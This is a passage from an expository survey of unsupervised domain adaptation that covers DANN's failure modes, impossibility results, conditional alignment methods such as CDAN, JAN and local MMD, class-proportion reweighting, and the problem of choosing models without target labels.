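The source-only network had little room to improve, and training with DANN made it much worse. With class shares in this range, exact matching and perfect source predictions need not cause a target error above 30%, so class proportions can account for most of DANN's 33% error, but not all of it. Associative adaptation, which matches the domains more loosely and assumes that the features form clusters, lost only two points.

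*Support and Invertibility in Domain-Invariant Representations* (Johansson, Sontag and Ranganath, 2019) again used MNIST as the source and removed digit classes from the target one at a time. When the target was also MNIST, DANN got steadily worse as the class proportions of the source and target diverged. When the target was MNIST-M, DANN helped while few digits were missing but ended up no better than a source-only network.

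The researchers then froze the DANN encoder and trained a new predictor on target labels. It did almost as well as a network trained entirely on the target, so the features still separated the target classes. But this doesn't mean e* was low, because e* requires one predictor to work in both domains. In the example on the line, a predictor retrained on target labels would also be perfect, even though e* is 1.

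### What merging inputs does to the labels

Johansson and colleagues point out that covariate shift can hold for the inputs but not for the features. The label probabilities for a feature value z are the average of those for all the inputs that the encoder maps to z, weighted by how common each input is in the domain. On the line, the encoder maps the source input −0.75 and the target input 1.25 to the same feature, 0.25, although their labels differ.

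An invertible encoder never maps two inputs to the same features, so it preserves covariate shift. But if the domains share no inputs, it gives them no features in common. An encoder therefore has to discard information to match the features of MNIST and MNIST-M.

Johansson and colleagues therefore proved a bound with a separate term for this loss. For classification error under covariate shift, it is

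e_T ≤ weighted source error + support gap + information loss.

The weighted source error multiplies each source example's error by p_T(z)/p_S(z) where the source density is at least some small number ε, and by 1 elsewhere. The support gap is how much more probability the target gives than the source to features where the source density is below ε and the target density is higher. The information loss, which can only be measured with target labels, compares the predictor's target error with the error it would have if each target feature kept its source label probabilities.

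On the encoded line, a predictor that is perfect in the source has a weighted error of 0 and a support gap of 0, but an information loss of 1. For the hospital with covariate shift, no encoder is necessary, so the information loss is 0. Both hospitals have plenty of positive and negative results, so the support gap is also 0 for a small enough ε. The weighted source error is 0.2, which equals the target error, whereas the bound based on d_HΔH was 0.84.

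Matching the source and target distributions is stricter than necessary. A predictor needs labelled source examples wherever target examples occur, but the two kinds need not be equally common there. Johansson and colleagues illustrate this with two pairs of distributions, one where the source covers the whole target and one where part of the target lies outside the source. With a Gaussian kernel, the MMD is larger for the pair with full coverage, whereas the support gap, with ε = 0.2, is 0 for that pair and 0.33 for the other.

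This bound is uninformative if the source and target features do not overlap at all, because the support gap is then 1. If ε is very small, a few source examples can get huge weights, which makes the estimate noisy. Johansson and colleagues suggest limiting the information loss by making the encoder keep enough detail to reconstruct its input. For MNIST-M, however, that detail includes the coloured backgrounds that the encoder is supposed to remove.

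They also give a two-dimensional version of the cows and camels problem. Covariate shift holds, but both the right and the wrong encoder fit the source labels and unlabelled target data, so no method could identify the right one.

### Limits on every method

*Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation* (Ben-David, Luu and colleagues, 2010) considers three assumptions: covariate shift, a small divergence d_HΔH, and a small e*. Adaptation can succeed if the divergence and e* are both small. If only one of them is assumed to be small, no method can guarantee success even under covariate shift, whether or not it aligns features and however much source data and unlabelled target data it has.

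The proof for covariate shift with a small divergence uses many closely spaced points between 0 and 1. The source occupies the odd-numbered points and the target the even-numbered ones. Every source point has label 0. If H contains threshold rules, two of them can disagree only on an interval, and every interval contains nearly equal shares of both domains, so the divergence is tiny.

Consider two targets, one in which every label is 0 and one in which every label is 1. Both satisfy covariate shift, since no point occurs in both domains. The learner receives the same data in either case, so its errors on the two targets add up to 1, and at least one is ½ or more. Therefore, for every learner, at least one of the two targets gives it at least a 50% chance of an error of ½ or more.

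The covariate shift assumption doesn't help here because it constrains labels only for inputs that occur in both domains. Siry and colleagues point out that no picture belongs to both SVHN and MNIST, so the assumption doesn't constrain the labels in that task.

In a second pair of examples, again with identical training data, reweighting helps in one case and hurts in the other. The source is uniform between 0 and 1, with label 0 between 0.7 and 0.9 and label 1 elsewhere. The target is uniform between 0.9 and 1, and the available rules output 1 below some threshold and 0 above it. The best rule for the source puts the threshold at 0.7 and misclassifies the points above 0.9. Reweighting uses only those points, so it moves the threshold to 1. If the target labels are all 1, this reduces the target error from 1 to 0. If they are all 0, which violates covariate shift, it raises the error from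 0 to 1.

Later work made stronger assumptions. *On the Hardness of Domain Adaptation*, by Ben-David and Urner, shows that even when some rule in a small class is perfect in the target, the total sample needed can grow without limit as the number of possible inputs grows. The paper also describes settings where most of that sample can be unlabelled target data, so unlabelled data can provably help.

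### Encoders that are too flexible

A more flexible network has more ways to reach a low objective with the wrong encoder. Chuang, Torralba and Jegelka (2020), in *Estimating Generalization under Distribution Shifts via Domain-Invariant Representations*, give an example with two-dimensional inputs and one-dimensional features. The class proportions differ slightly between the domains, so the correct linear encoder leaves a small discrepancy. A complicated nonlinear encoder can remove that discrepancy by mapping each target class to the wrong source class. The resulting predictions are wrong for every target example, yet the objective is lower than with the correct encoder.

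Their bound on target error therefore includes a term for the flexibility of the encoder. When the same predictor is applied to the outputs of two encoders, g and g′, the resulting predictions disagree at some rate in each domain. The term is the largest gap between the two domains' rates over all choices of predictor and encoders. Moving the alignment penalty to a deeper layer makes the features easier to match because the encoder then includes more layers, but it also increases this term.

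Chuang and colleagues tested this with DANN by adding convolutional layers to the encoder. Target error first fell and then rose. At the worst depth, it was 19.8% higher than at the best depth for MNIST to MNIST-M, and 8.8% higher for SVHN to MNIST. When they added seven layers to the predictor instead, the MNIST-M error fell by 0.9%. Error on product reviews and Office-31 also fell and then rose as the encoder got deeper. The width of the layers mattered less than their number.

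The position of the alignment penalty mattered too. With the total depth fixed, the gap between the best and worst positions was 19.5% for MNIST to MNIST-M and 10.4% for SVHN to MNIST.

The type of layer also made a large difference. Chuang and colleagues replaced the convolutional encoder for MNIST to MNIST-M with a fully connected one, whose structure does not reflect which pixels are neighbours. Target error was much higher, and with more layers DANN did worse than a network with no adaptation. In two-dimensional plots, the domains overlapped with both encoders. However, the convolutional encoder placed most target digits with source digits of the same class, while the fully connected one mixed up the classes.

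Chuang and colleagues used this ambiguity to test models without target labels. After training a model, they train a second one to disagree with it on as many target examples as possible while keeping its own source error and discrepancy low. If the second model can disagree on many examples, the objective has not determined their labels. They use the rate of disagreement to estimate the first model's target error. For DANN models, the estimate was off by an average of 0.043 on digits and 0.021 on Office-31. The method assumes that at least one model with a low objective also has a low target error.

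### Would a real network find the bad encoder?

A small neural network can match the encoder in the counterexample on the line at every data point, although that encoder may seem unnatural. It shifts the two domains in opposite directions, and its formula jumps at 0, which a neural network cannot do. But no data lie between 0 and 1, so the network can replace the jump with a slope there. The resulting function bends only at 0 and 1, so two ReLU units (which output 0 for negative inputs and leave positive ones unchanged) plus a linear term are enough to build it.

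The good encoder is simpler because it bends only once. It follows x + 1 up to 0.5 and 2 − x after that, so one ReLU unit and a linear term are enough. If training favours simple functions, it may find this encoder more easily. But if label 1 in the target lay above 1.5 instead of below it, the encoder with two bends would be right and the simpler one wrong everywhere, even though the source labels and all the unlabelled data would be the same. A preference for simple functions therefore helps only when the simpler encoder matches the target labels.

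Siry and colleagues argue that deep adaptation works largely because common practice includes suitable preferences of this kind. To measure how well features transfer before any alignment, they gave each target image the majority label of its 50 nearest source images, using an 18-layer ResNet pre-trained on ImageNet.

| Features | SVHN → MNIST | Amazon → Webcam |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on the source only | 56% | 26% |
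| Pre-trained, not trained on the source | 25% | 91% |
| Pre-trained, then trained on the source | 84% | 88% |

Pre-training alone put most target office photographs near source images of the right class, but for the digits it helped only in combination with source training. In both cases, an alignment method applied to the pre-trained and fine-tuned network would start with most classes correctly paired and would only need to preserve those pairings. Alignment does not always do so. On Office-31 with pre-training, DANN lowered accuracy on average, including by 8% from DSLR to Webcam.

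Data augmentation can also supply the missing knowledge. DANN scored only 15% on MNIST to SVHN, even with a pre-trained network, but it scored 60% when Siry and colleagues randomised the colours of the MNIST digits and backgrounds during training. This in effect built in the assumption that colour does not affect the label, without giving the adversary any new information about the target classes.

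A preference for the wrong feature can lower a network's accuracy on the target. In another experiment, Siry and colleagues set one of ten pixels in the corner of each photograph to grey, and the task was to identify it. In the source, the pixel's position always matched the type of object in the photograph, but in the target the two were unrelated. A network without pre-training used the pixel and scored 95% on the target with no alignment. A pre-trained network did worse, because pre-training had made it more sensitive to objects than to single pixels.

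### A positive guarantee and its assumptions

A theorem can guarantee success if it assumes that the encoder pairs the classes correctly. *Joint Contrastive-Adversarial Representation Learning for Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (Jiao, Kang and colleagues, 2026) proves such a guarantee for a two-stage method. The first stage trains an encoder on unlabelled data from both domains. An adversarial loss matches the domains, while a contrastive loss gives altered copies of the same input similar features and different inputs dissimilar ones. The second stage freezes the encoder and trains a predictor on source labels.

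The guarantee rests on these assumptions:

- Covariate shift holds for the original inputs.
- The features have the same distribution in both domains.
- Given the features, the labels have the same distribution in both domains.
- The ideal encoder, domain classifier and predictor are smooth functions, and the features stay within a fixed range.
- If the loss in the first stage is close to its minimum, the learned features are close to the ideal ones.

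The third assumption excludes the counterexample on the line, where the labels are opposite at every feature value. Together with the second, it also implies that the class proportions are equal in both domains, which excludes label shift. The last assumption is that the unlabelled data are enough to identify the right encoder. On the line, both encoders match the domains perfectly, so the contrastive loss would have to be lower for the correct one.

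Under these conditions, and with enough unlabelled data, the predictor's average loss approaches the best possible value at a rate of m^(−β/(2β+d)), up to logarithmic factors. Here m is the number of labelled source examples, d is the number of features and β measures smoothness. The rate does not depend on p, the number of input values (such as pixels), which helps because p is usually much larger than d. Even so, with β = 1 and d = 10, halving the bound on the gap between the predictor's loss and the best possible loss takes about 4,000 times as many labels.

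Having more pixels instead increases the amount of unlabelled data needed. The theorem requires at least m^(2(β+p+d+2)/(2β+d)) unlabelled examples. For MNIST images, which have 784 pixels, the exponent is about 133 with the same β and d, so even ten labelled images would need about 10¹³³ unlabelled ones. The theorem therefore describes how errors shrink in principle and doesn't predict results on real datasets.

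Jiao and colleagues also trained the method from scratch on real images. On Office-31, the ResNet version beat DANN on four of six tasks, but DANN had a higher average, 29.1% against 24.7%, because it did far better on the two tasks between the similar camera domains. On Office-Home, the ResNet version scored below the source-only baseline on all six tasks in their main comparison.

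## Can matching be made to respect the classes?

Jiao and colleagues had to assume that, given the features, the labels have the same distribution in both domains. Several methods try to make this assumption hold by matching each class separately, so that the features of target dogs align with those of source dogs. This is difficult because the target images are unlabeled.

*Domain Adaptation with Asymmetrically-Relaxed Distribution Alignment* (Wu, Kaushik and colleagues, 2019) uses images of cats and dogs to show what goes wrong otherwise. Half the source images show dogs, but only a quarter of the target images do. Matching the whole domains then forces errors, as in the hospital example of label shift. The table shows how many images a predictor would label "dog" or "cat" from the encoder's features if it made no errors on the source.

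| Per 100 images | Dog region | Cat region |
|---|---|---|
| Source | 50 dogs | 50 cats |
| Target, whole domains matched | 25 dogs, 25 cats | 50 cats |
| Target, classes matched separately | 25 dogs | 75 cats |

Matching whole domains limits target accuracy to 75%, while matching class by class allows 100%.

Tachet des Combes, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Domain Adaptation with Conditional Distribution Matching and Generalized Label Shift*, call the second situation generalised label shift. Each class's features have the same distribution in both domains, but the class proportions may differ. Any predictor using these features therefore has the same error rate in both domains on dogs, and also on cats. The sum of its source and target errors is then at most twice its source error rate on the worst class, which can be measured from source labels alone. This bound doesn't include the unmeasurable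 term e*, but it holds only if the encoder achieves generalised label shift, and checking that would require target labels.

### Matching features and predictions jointly

The deep adaptation network (DAN) penalises the MMD of each layer separately. Long, Zhu and colleagues (2016), in *Deep Transfer Learning with Joint Adaptation Networks*, replaced these separate penalties with one for the joint distribution of several layers. The joint adaptation network (JAN) minimises the source loss plus λ times a squared MMD whose kernel is a product over the layers:

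k(i, j) = k₁(i, j) · k₂(i, j) · …

In a ResNet, the penalty uses the last feature layer and the class outputs. Two images with a similarity of 0.8 in their features but 0.1 in their class outputs have a joint similarity of 0.08. An image that the network classifies as a cat therefore has little influence on how the penalty affects images classified as dogs. Computing the penalty requires no adversary, and the linear-time estimate of the MMD still applies. Long and colleagues also tried an adversarial version, with extra layers trained to maximize the joint MMD, but it raised average accuracy on Office-31 by only 0.3 points.

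Long, Cao and colleagues applied a similar idea to DANN in *Conditional Adversarial Domain Adaptation* (2017). In their conditional domain adversarial network (CDAN), the domain classifier receives the outer product of the features z and the predicted class probabilities p, which is every feature multiplied by every probability. If the features are (3, 5) and the predicted probabilities are 0.9 for dog and 0.1 for cat, the domain classifier receives (2.7, 4.5, 0.3, 0.5).

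To see why this helps, suppose each image has one feature. Source dogs lie at −1 and source cats at +1, while target dogs lie at −3 and target cats at +3. With balanced classes, both domains have a mean of 0, so a linear domain classifier trained on the feature alone does no better than chance. If the class predictions are correct and certain, the outer products are as follows.

| | Dogs | Cats |
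|---|---|---|
| Source | (−1, 0) | (0, 1) |
| Target | (−3, 0) | (0, 3) |

Subtracting the first coordinate from the second gives 1 for every source image and 3 for every target image, so a linear classifier now separates the domains perfectly. Concatenating the predictions with the features instead of multiplying them would not have this effect, and Long and colleagues found that it worked poorly.

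CDAN keeps DANN's objective, L_y − λL_d, but also weights each example in the domain loss L_d by

w = 1 + exp(−H), where H = −Σ p_c log p_c.

H is the entropy of the prediction. It is 0 when the network assigns all the probability to one class, which gives a weight of 2. The weight falls to 1 + 1/K when the prediction is uniform over K classes, so uncertain examples count for less than certain ones, but at least half as much. In each step, the domain classifier learns to predict the domain from the outer product, while the encoder and the predictor learn to classify the source examples and to increase the domain classifier's error. In DANN, only the encoder learns to increase that error.

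With 256 features and 65 classes, the outer product has 16,640 entries. For products with more than 4,096 entries, Long and colleagues suggest a smaller random approximation, which lowered accuracy on Office-31 by about a point. CDAN is still in use. *Learning from imperfect quantum data via unsupervised domain adaptation with classical shadows* applies it, with entropy weights, to measurements of quantum states.

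CDAN does not solve the problem of unequal class proportions. In the average outer product, which Long and colleagues describe as a list of class means, each mean is multiplied by that class's share of the examples. Suppose the features are correctly aligned, with dogs at −1 and cats at +1 in both domains. If half the source examples but only a quarter of the target examples are dogs, the averages are (−0.5, 0.5) and (−0.25, 0.75), so the domain classifier can still tell the domains apart. Tachet des Combes and colleagues point out that the only way to prevent this is to mislabel some examples.

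### Weighting pairs by predicted class

Zhu, Zhuang and colleagues (2021), in *Deep Subdomain Adaptation Network for Image Classification*, avoid this by computing a separate MMD for each class and averaging over the K classes:

D = (1/K) Σ_c ‖Σᵢ w_ic φ(zᵢ) − Σⱼ w′_jc φ(z′ⱼ)‖².

This is the local MMD. A source image's weight w_ic is 1 divided by the number of source images in class c if the image belongs to that class, and 0 otherwise. A target image's weight w′_jc is its predicted probability of class c divided by the sum of those probabilities over all target images. If three target images have dog probabilities of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.1, their weights in the dog comparison are 0.56, 0.38 and 0.06. An image that might be either animal contributes to both comparisons.

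The weights for each class add up to 1 in each domain, so the class proportions cancel out. In the example with a quarter dogs, the local MMD is zero when dogs match dogs and cats match cats. *Simulations of Common Unsupervised Domain Adaptation Algorithms for Image Classification* recommends the local MMD for unbalanced data for this reason, since an ordinary MMD can align a small class with a larger one. But the proportions cancel correctly only if the predicted classes are right.

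### Reported gains

The original comparisons, made with 50-layer ResNets (101 layers for VisDA), are now mainly of historical interest. Each cell gives the unconditional method's accuracy, then the conditional method's.

| Methods compared | Office-31 | Office-Home | VisDA |
|---|---|---|---|
| DAN → JAN | 80.4% → 84.3% | 56.3% → 58.3% | 62.8% → 65.7% |
| DANN → CDAN with entropy weights | 82.2% → 87.7% | 57.6% → 65.8% | not reported |
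| DAN → local MMD | 81.3% → 88.4% | 56.3% → 67.6% | 62.8% → 75.1% |

Local MMD shows the largest gains, and even without an adversary it did slightly better than CDAN on both Office collections. However, most of the baseline figures come from earlier papers, so differences in implementation may account for part of each gain. Tachet des Combes and colleagues later ran DANN and CDAN themselves. On the six Office-Home tasks that start from art or clip art, CDAN without entropy weights beat DANN by 4.9 points, compared with 6.7 in the original figures. On Office-31 its lead held up, at 4.5 points. Conditioning seems to improve on plain DANN, but by somewhat less than the first reports suggested.

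### When wrong predictions guide the matching

All three methods use the network's own predictions in place of the missing target labels. Suppose the target contains 100 dogs and 100 cats, and the network classifies 30 of the dogs as cats. Local MMD then compares the source cats with 130 target images. The encoder can lower the penalty by moving the 30 dogs closer to the source cats. This makes the predictor more confident that they are cats, which gives them more weight in the next comparison. The penalty can reach zero while 15% of the target images are still misclassified.

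Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that wrong labels may do harm. They use probabilities instead of definite labels to limit the damage, and report that the predicted labels usually become more accurate as training goes on. Their theoretical argument does not establish this. They bound e* by a sum that includes the error rate of the predicted target labels, and assume that training will reduce that rate. But the network makes those predictions, so this rate is its own target error, which the theory is supposed to bound.

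CDAN's entropy weights help when the classifier is uncertain about the examples it gets wrong. Long and colleagues checked this on Office-31 and found that wrong predictions tended to have much higher entropy than correct ones. But a wrong prediction made with confidence still gets full weight, and matching tends to make the classifier more confident in its wrong predictions.

Conditioning on predictions cannot reveal a complete swap of classes. In Zhao and colleagues' one-dimensional counterexample, the target features match the source features exactly, but the labels are reversed. The same predictor acts on both domains, so its predictions also match, as does every combination of features and predictions. The losses of JAN, CDAN and local MMD would all indicate a perfect match, with a target error of 1. Tachet des Combes and colleagues prove more generally that the outer product used by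 CDAN has the same Jensen-Shannon divergence between domains as the features alone, because each determines the other, so an ideal domain classifier would do no better with the outer product than with the features.

The benefit must therefore come from the limits of real domain classifiers, as in the linear example, and from how training proceeds. If most target images start near source images of the right class, conditioning pulls them towards that class, whereas DANN might push them into any gap in the source distribution. Pre-trained networks often place target images this way, as Siry and colleagues found in their experiment. If too many target images start near the wrong class, conditioning would strengthen those errors.

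A few target labels can remove this circularity. Tanwani trains the predictor on labelled examples from both domains, then uses it to label the remaining target images, keeping only the most confident predictions in each class. A separate domain classifier for each class is used to match the domains. This raised recognition accuracy from 26.8% to 91.0% for a robot that sorts objects from a cluttered floor, but the adaptation is no longer unsupervised because it uses target labels.

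### Asking for coverage instead of equality

Wu and colleagues deal with unequal proportions without predicting target classes at all. They require only that target features be at most 1 + β times as dense as source features everywhere:

p_T(z) / p_S(z) ≤ 1 + β.

With β = 0, the condition requires exact matching. In the cats and dogs example, the correct arrangement has a ratio of 0.75/0.5 = 1.5 for cats and 0.25/0.5 = 0.5 for dogs, so β = 0.5 is enough to allow it. The condition is asymmetric because it allows source features where there are no target features, but not the reverse.

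If the condition holds, the target error satisfies

e_T(h) ≤ (1 + β) e_S(h) + label mismatch,

where the last term is the average difference, over target features, between the label probabilities in the two domains. A larger β tolerates a larger change in class proportions but multiplies the source error by more. Nobody can read the right β off unlabelled data.

Several discrepancies are zero exactly when the condition holds. The simplest to implement modifies DANN by sorting:

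1. Score each source example in the batch with the domain classifier.
2. Keep the fraction 1/(1 + β) that looks most like the target, and ignore the rest.
3. Carry out the adversarial update with the remaining source examples and all the target examples.

With β = 0.5, the method keeps two thirds of the source examples. Out of 50 dogs and 50 cats, it could keep about 17 dogs and all the cats, which matches the target's proportions. Wu and colleagues admit that sorting within small batches has no theoretical justification, but they found it worked well.

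The experiments used digits, with a balanced source and a target that contained either all ten digits or only half of them. When half the digits are missing, the others are twice as common in the target as in the source, so β must be at least 1. The last column gives results for β = 4.

| Task | Target digits | Source-only baseline | DANN | DANN with sorting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST → USPS | 0–4 | 74.3% | 50.0% | 81.0% |
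| MNIST → USPS | 5–9 | 59.5% | 28.2% | 60.8% |
| MNIST → USPS | All | 66.7% | 78.5% | 82.0% |
| USPS → MNIST | 0–4 | 69.4% | 57.6% | 83.5% |
| USPS → MNIST | 5–9 | 30.3% | 37.1% | 41.1% |
| USPS → MNIST | All | 49.4% | 81.9% | 75.6% |

DANN did worse than no adaptation in three of the four unbalanced cases, by as much as 31 points. Sorting beat both alternatives in all four, though in one case it beat the baseline by barely a point. When the proportions had not changed, the slack was unnecessary and led to a loss of about 6 points (last row).

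The relaxed condition still permits swapped classes. To rule them out, Wu and colleagues assume that the target consists of connected clusters, each with a single label and each overlapping the source. For example, the source might contain small and medium-sized cats and dogs, and the target medium-sized and large ones. A continuous encoder maps each connected cluster to a connected set of features. If the features of source cats and dogs lie in separate regions, and the target features stay within those regions, the large cats must be mapped to the same region as the medium-sized cats. This argument fails for MNIST and MNIST-M, which hardly overlap.

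### Estimating the class proportions

Tachet des Combes and colleagues instead estimate how common each class is in the target, weight each source class by its target share divided by its source share, and match the target to the reweighted source. The same weights are used to correct for label shift.

Counting predicted classes in the target would give a biased answer, because the predictor makes mistakes. But source labels show what kind of mistakes it makes. Suppose half the source images are dogs and the predictor is right on 90% of dogs and 80% of cats. Its confusion matrix C contains the share of source images with each combination of predicted and true class:

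| | True dog | True cat |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted dog | 0.45 | 0.10 |
| Predicted cat | 0.05 | 0.40 |

Suppose it then calls 37.5% of the target images dogs and 62.5% cats. If generalised label shift holds, it makes the same kinds of mistake in both domains, so the weights satisfy

0.45 w_dog + 0.10 w_cat = 0.375

0.05 w_dog + 0.40 w_cat = 0.625.

The solution is w_dog = 0.5 and w_cat = 1.5, so a quarter of the target images are dogs, not 37.5%. In matrix form, w = C⁻¹μ, where μ contains the predicted target shares. In the hospital example in the first section, the same reasoning showed that 90% of the target patients were ill.

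The matrix has no inverse when the predictor's outputs do not distinguish the classes. For two classes, this happens when the two error rates add up to 1. A predictor that calls everything a dog has error rates of 0 and 1, and one that guesses at random has error rates of ½ and ½. In both cases, the predicted shares are the same whatever the true proportions. With more classes, there is also no inverse if the predictor's outputs for one class are a weighted combination of its outputs for the others. A class missing from the source gives a column of zeros, which also leaves the matrix without an inverse.

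The estimate becomes unreliable even before that point. For two classes, any error in the predicted dog share is divided by 1 minus the sum of the error rates. In the example, the divisor is 0.7, so an error of 1 percentage point becomes 1.4 points. If both error rates were 45%, it would become 10 points. Tachet des Combes and colleagues therefore avoid inverting the matrix and look for the non-negative weights that minimise ‖μ − Cw‖², subject to the implied target shares adding up to 1.

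Training starts with every weight at 1. During each pass through the data, the algorithm trains the network with the current weights in the domain loss and collects C and μ. It then solves for new weights and averages them equally with the old ones. The label loss gets separate weights that make every class count equally. The extra computing time is negligible.

To test the method, the researchers unbalanced the source by keeping only 30% of the images in half of the classes.

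| Unbalanced source | No adaptation | DANN | Reweighted DANN | CDAN | Reweighted CDAN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST and USPS | 75.7% | 83.2% | 92.5% | 88.2% | 93.2% |
| VisDA | 49.0% | 52.9% | 60.2% | 60.2% | 65.8% |
| Office-31 | 75.7% | 76.2% | 82.6% | 81.6% | 83.9% |
| Office-Home | 51.3% | 51.8% | 57.6% | 56.3% | 61.2% |

On the two Office collections, plain DANN did hardly better than no adaptation. Reweighting added 5.8 to 9.3 points to DANN, 2.3 to 5.6 to CDAN, and 2.0 to 6.5 to JAN on the three collections where the researchers tested it. On the original, more balanced data, the gains were at most 2.7 points for DANN and about 1 point for CDAN. In 100 digit tasks with varying class proportions, reweighting improved DANN in all 100 and CDAN in 94, and it helped most where the proportions differed most.

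These accuracies are the best each method reached during training, and identifying them requires target labels. Reporting the best accuracy favours plain DANN, whose accuracy on the unbalanced digits declined after a few passes while the reweighted version's kept rising.

The estimate is also circular, because it relies on generalised label shift, which training is supposed to produce and which does not hold at the start. Suppose the predictor in the example is right on 80% of source cats but only 40% of target cats. It then labels 67.5% of the target images as dogs, and the equations give a dog share of about 68% when the true share is 25%. The next round of training would match the target to a source with far too many dogs.

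The method can also get stuck on wrong weights. Tachet des Combes and colleagues prove that if the source error is zero and the target features match the source features under some set of weights, the method will estimate those same weights, even if they are wrong. For instance, if dogs and cats have completely swapped places, the method estimates 75% dogs, the features match perfectly under that estimate, and the weights stop changing. In their experiments, the weights moved towards the true values but did not reach them. Supplying the true weights raised the accuracy of reweighted DANN on unbalanced Office-Home from 57.6% to 60.9%, which suggests how much accuracy is lost by estimating them.

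### When a whole group is missing

Class weights cannot represent a group that the source lacks. *Unsupervised Domain Adaptation for Binary Classification with an Unobservable Source Subpopulation* (Ying, Jin and colleagues, 2025) studies photographs of waterbirds and landbirds against backgrounds of land or water. The source has no waterbirds on water, while the target has all four combinations. Both classes are present in the source, so the class counts do not show that a group is missing.

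In such a source, every bird on water is a landbird, so a predictor can use the water background to identify landbirds without error. It will then tend to misclassify the target's waterbirds on water as landbirds. Ying and colleagues warn that adversarial alignment can make this worse by matching the unseen group to one that the source contains, a failure they call collapse. Reweighting the classes does not help if the features retain the background, because waterbirds then look different in the two domains and generalised label shift does not hold.

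Their solution assumes that the background is known for every image and that each combination of bird and background looks the same in both domains. The target's water scenes are then a mixture of landbirds, whose appearance is known from the source, and waterbirds, whose appearance has to be inferred. Suppose landbirds make up 40% of these scenes, and some region of the feature space contains 10% of the source's landbirds on water but 40% of the target's water scenes. Landbirds in that region then make up 0.4 × 10% = 4% of the target's water scenes. The other 36% must be waterbirds, so a bird in that region has a 36/40 = 90% chance of being a waterbird, even though the source contains no waterbirds on water.

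The calculation depends on the 40% share of landbirds, which Ying and colleagues estimate by matching distributions. The estimate works only if the missing group differs enough from the visible one. If waterbirds and landbirds looked alike on water, they could not estimate the share from any number of unlabelled photographs. In their experiments on simulated and real data, the method was more accurate than baselines that ignored the missing group. But the user has to know which group is missing, and the method needs a background label for every target image, which the methods above do not.

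## How much do these methods help in controlled comparisons?

Every method described so far has settings that someone must choose, such as the trade-off weight λ, the learning rate and when to stop training. In ordinary supervised learning, researchers try several settings and keep the model that is most accurate on labelled examples held out from training. This procedure assumes that training and test data have the same distribution, which unsupervised adaptation violates by definition. You, Wang and colleagues (2019) note in *Towards Accurate Model Selection in Deep Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* that real applications often violate this assumption.

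*Towards Practical Algorithm Selection for Unsupervised Domain Adaptation in Medical Imaging* (2026) describes the task as picking one checkpoint (a copy of a network saved at some stage of its training) from candidates that differ in algorithm, settings and training time. A validator is a score that ranks the candidates without using target labels.

Most published research has avoided the problem of choosing models without target labels by using those labels. *Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (Musgrave, Belongie and Lim, 2021) examined 49 conference papers, 35 of which came with official code. In 30 of the 35, the code chose models by their accuracy on the full set of target labels (the "oracle" validator). None of those papers mentioned this. Six papers reported using reverse validation or a form of importance weighting, but the code for five of them used the oracle.

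Oracle results show how well a method can do with ideal settings. A user without target labels has to expect less.

### Validators

Reverse validation scores a choice of settings in four steps:

1. Adapt a model from the labelled source to the unlabelled target.
2. Use this model to predict a label for every target example.
3. Treat the predictions as correct, ignore the source labels, and adapt a second model from the target back to the source.
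4. Measure the second model's accuracy on the source, where the true labels are known.

If the first model labels target examples haphazardly, a second model trained on those labels usually does poorly on the source. Mirkes and colleagues recommended this check, but it cannot detect swapped classes. It also doubles the training time and rates only a whole training run, so choosing a checkpoint within the run requires another validator.

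Three other validators avoid the second round of adaptation:

- Importance weighting measures accuracy on held-out source examples and gives more weight to those that resemble target examples.
- Prediction entropy measures how uncertain the model is about target examples and favours the most confident model.
- Soft neighbourhood density measures how many close neighbours each target example has and favours models that group target examples into dense clusters.

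Like reweighting during training, importance weighting breaks down when the domains hardly overlap. Deep embedded validation (DEV; You et al.) applies the weights to learned features and adjusts the score to reduce noise, but the adjustment can produce arbitrarily large values. A useless model can score well on the other two validators. A network that confidently gives every target image the same label has the lowest possible entropy, and if it also maps every image to the same point, it has the highest possible neighbourhood density.

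### Small gaps between algorithms, large losses from validators

Musgrave and colleagues reran algorithms from 20 papers on 19 transfer tasks. They used the same optimiser and batch size throughout and the same network within each task, and tried 100 random settings for each algorithm on each task. The table shows average accuracies with the oracle validator.

| Method | MNIST → MNIST-M | Office-31 | Office-Home |
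|---|---|---|---|
| Source-only baseline | 57.7% | 81.3% | 62.6% |
| ADDA | 84.9% | 76.2% | 59.7% |
| CORAL | 69.6% | 83.2% | 63.2% |
| MMD | 72.4% | 85.1% | 65.0% |
| MCD | 94.3% | 84.3% | 61.9% |
| CDAN | 88.1% | 85.3% | 66.0% |
| DANN | 93.8% | 86.7% | 65.7% |
| MCC | 63.1% | 87.9% | 69.8% |

The last method, minimum class confusion (MCC), trains the network not to split its prediction for a target image between several classes. It does this without aligning features.

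In Musgrave and colleagues' tests on Office-Home, DANN scored 3.1 points above the source-only baseline of 62.6%. In the older figures that Zhang and colleagues used, it scored 11.5 points above a baseline of 46.1%. The newer baseline is higher even though Musgrave and colleagues trained on 20% fewer images and tested on images that the networks had never seen. CDAN also lost its large lead over DANN, scoring 0.3 points higher on Office-Home and 1.4 points lower on Office-31.

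The newest methods also lost much of their advantage in the rerun. In papers from 2021, the best method's average lead over DANN was 15.7 points on the Office-31 task where it was widest, and 20.3 points on the equivalent Office-Home task. In the rerun, the widest leads were 5.6 and 7.9 points.

Musgrave and colleagues then used validators to choose the algorithm, settings and checkpoint on 11 of the tasks, after discarding any model whose source accuracy was below 98% of the baseline's. One validator, information maximisation, scores models highly if they make a confident prediction for each target image but spread these predictions over many classes.

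| Validator | Accuracy of chosen model | Best model available | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information maximisation | 68.7% | 82.6% | 13.9 points |
| DEV | 67.5% | 82.4% | 14.8 points |
| Neighbourhood density | 3.2% | 82.2% | 79.0 points |
| Neighbourhood density, reversed | 63.8% | 82.2% | 18.4 points |

Selecting models by neighbourhood density gave accuracy no better than guessing on every task. Ranking the models in the opposite order worked much better, which suggests that the densest clusters came from collapsed networks. DEV also selected models that performed at chance level when it was used without the source-accuracy filter. Even with the best validator in the table, the accuracy lost in model selection was far larger than the gap between DANN and the newest algorithms.

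Fixing the algorithm in advance helps. Across the four validators, the average loss with DANN ranged from 5.5 points for DEV to 11.5 for neighbourhood density. Losses ranged from 8.7 to 20.6 points with MMD and from 4.6 to 13.8 with CORAL. No validator was best for all three methods.

### A million checkpoints

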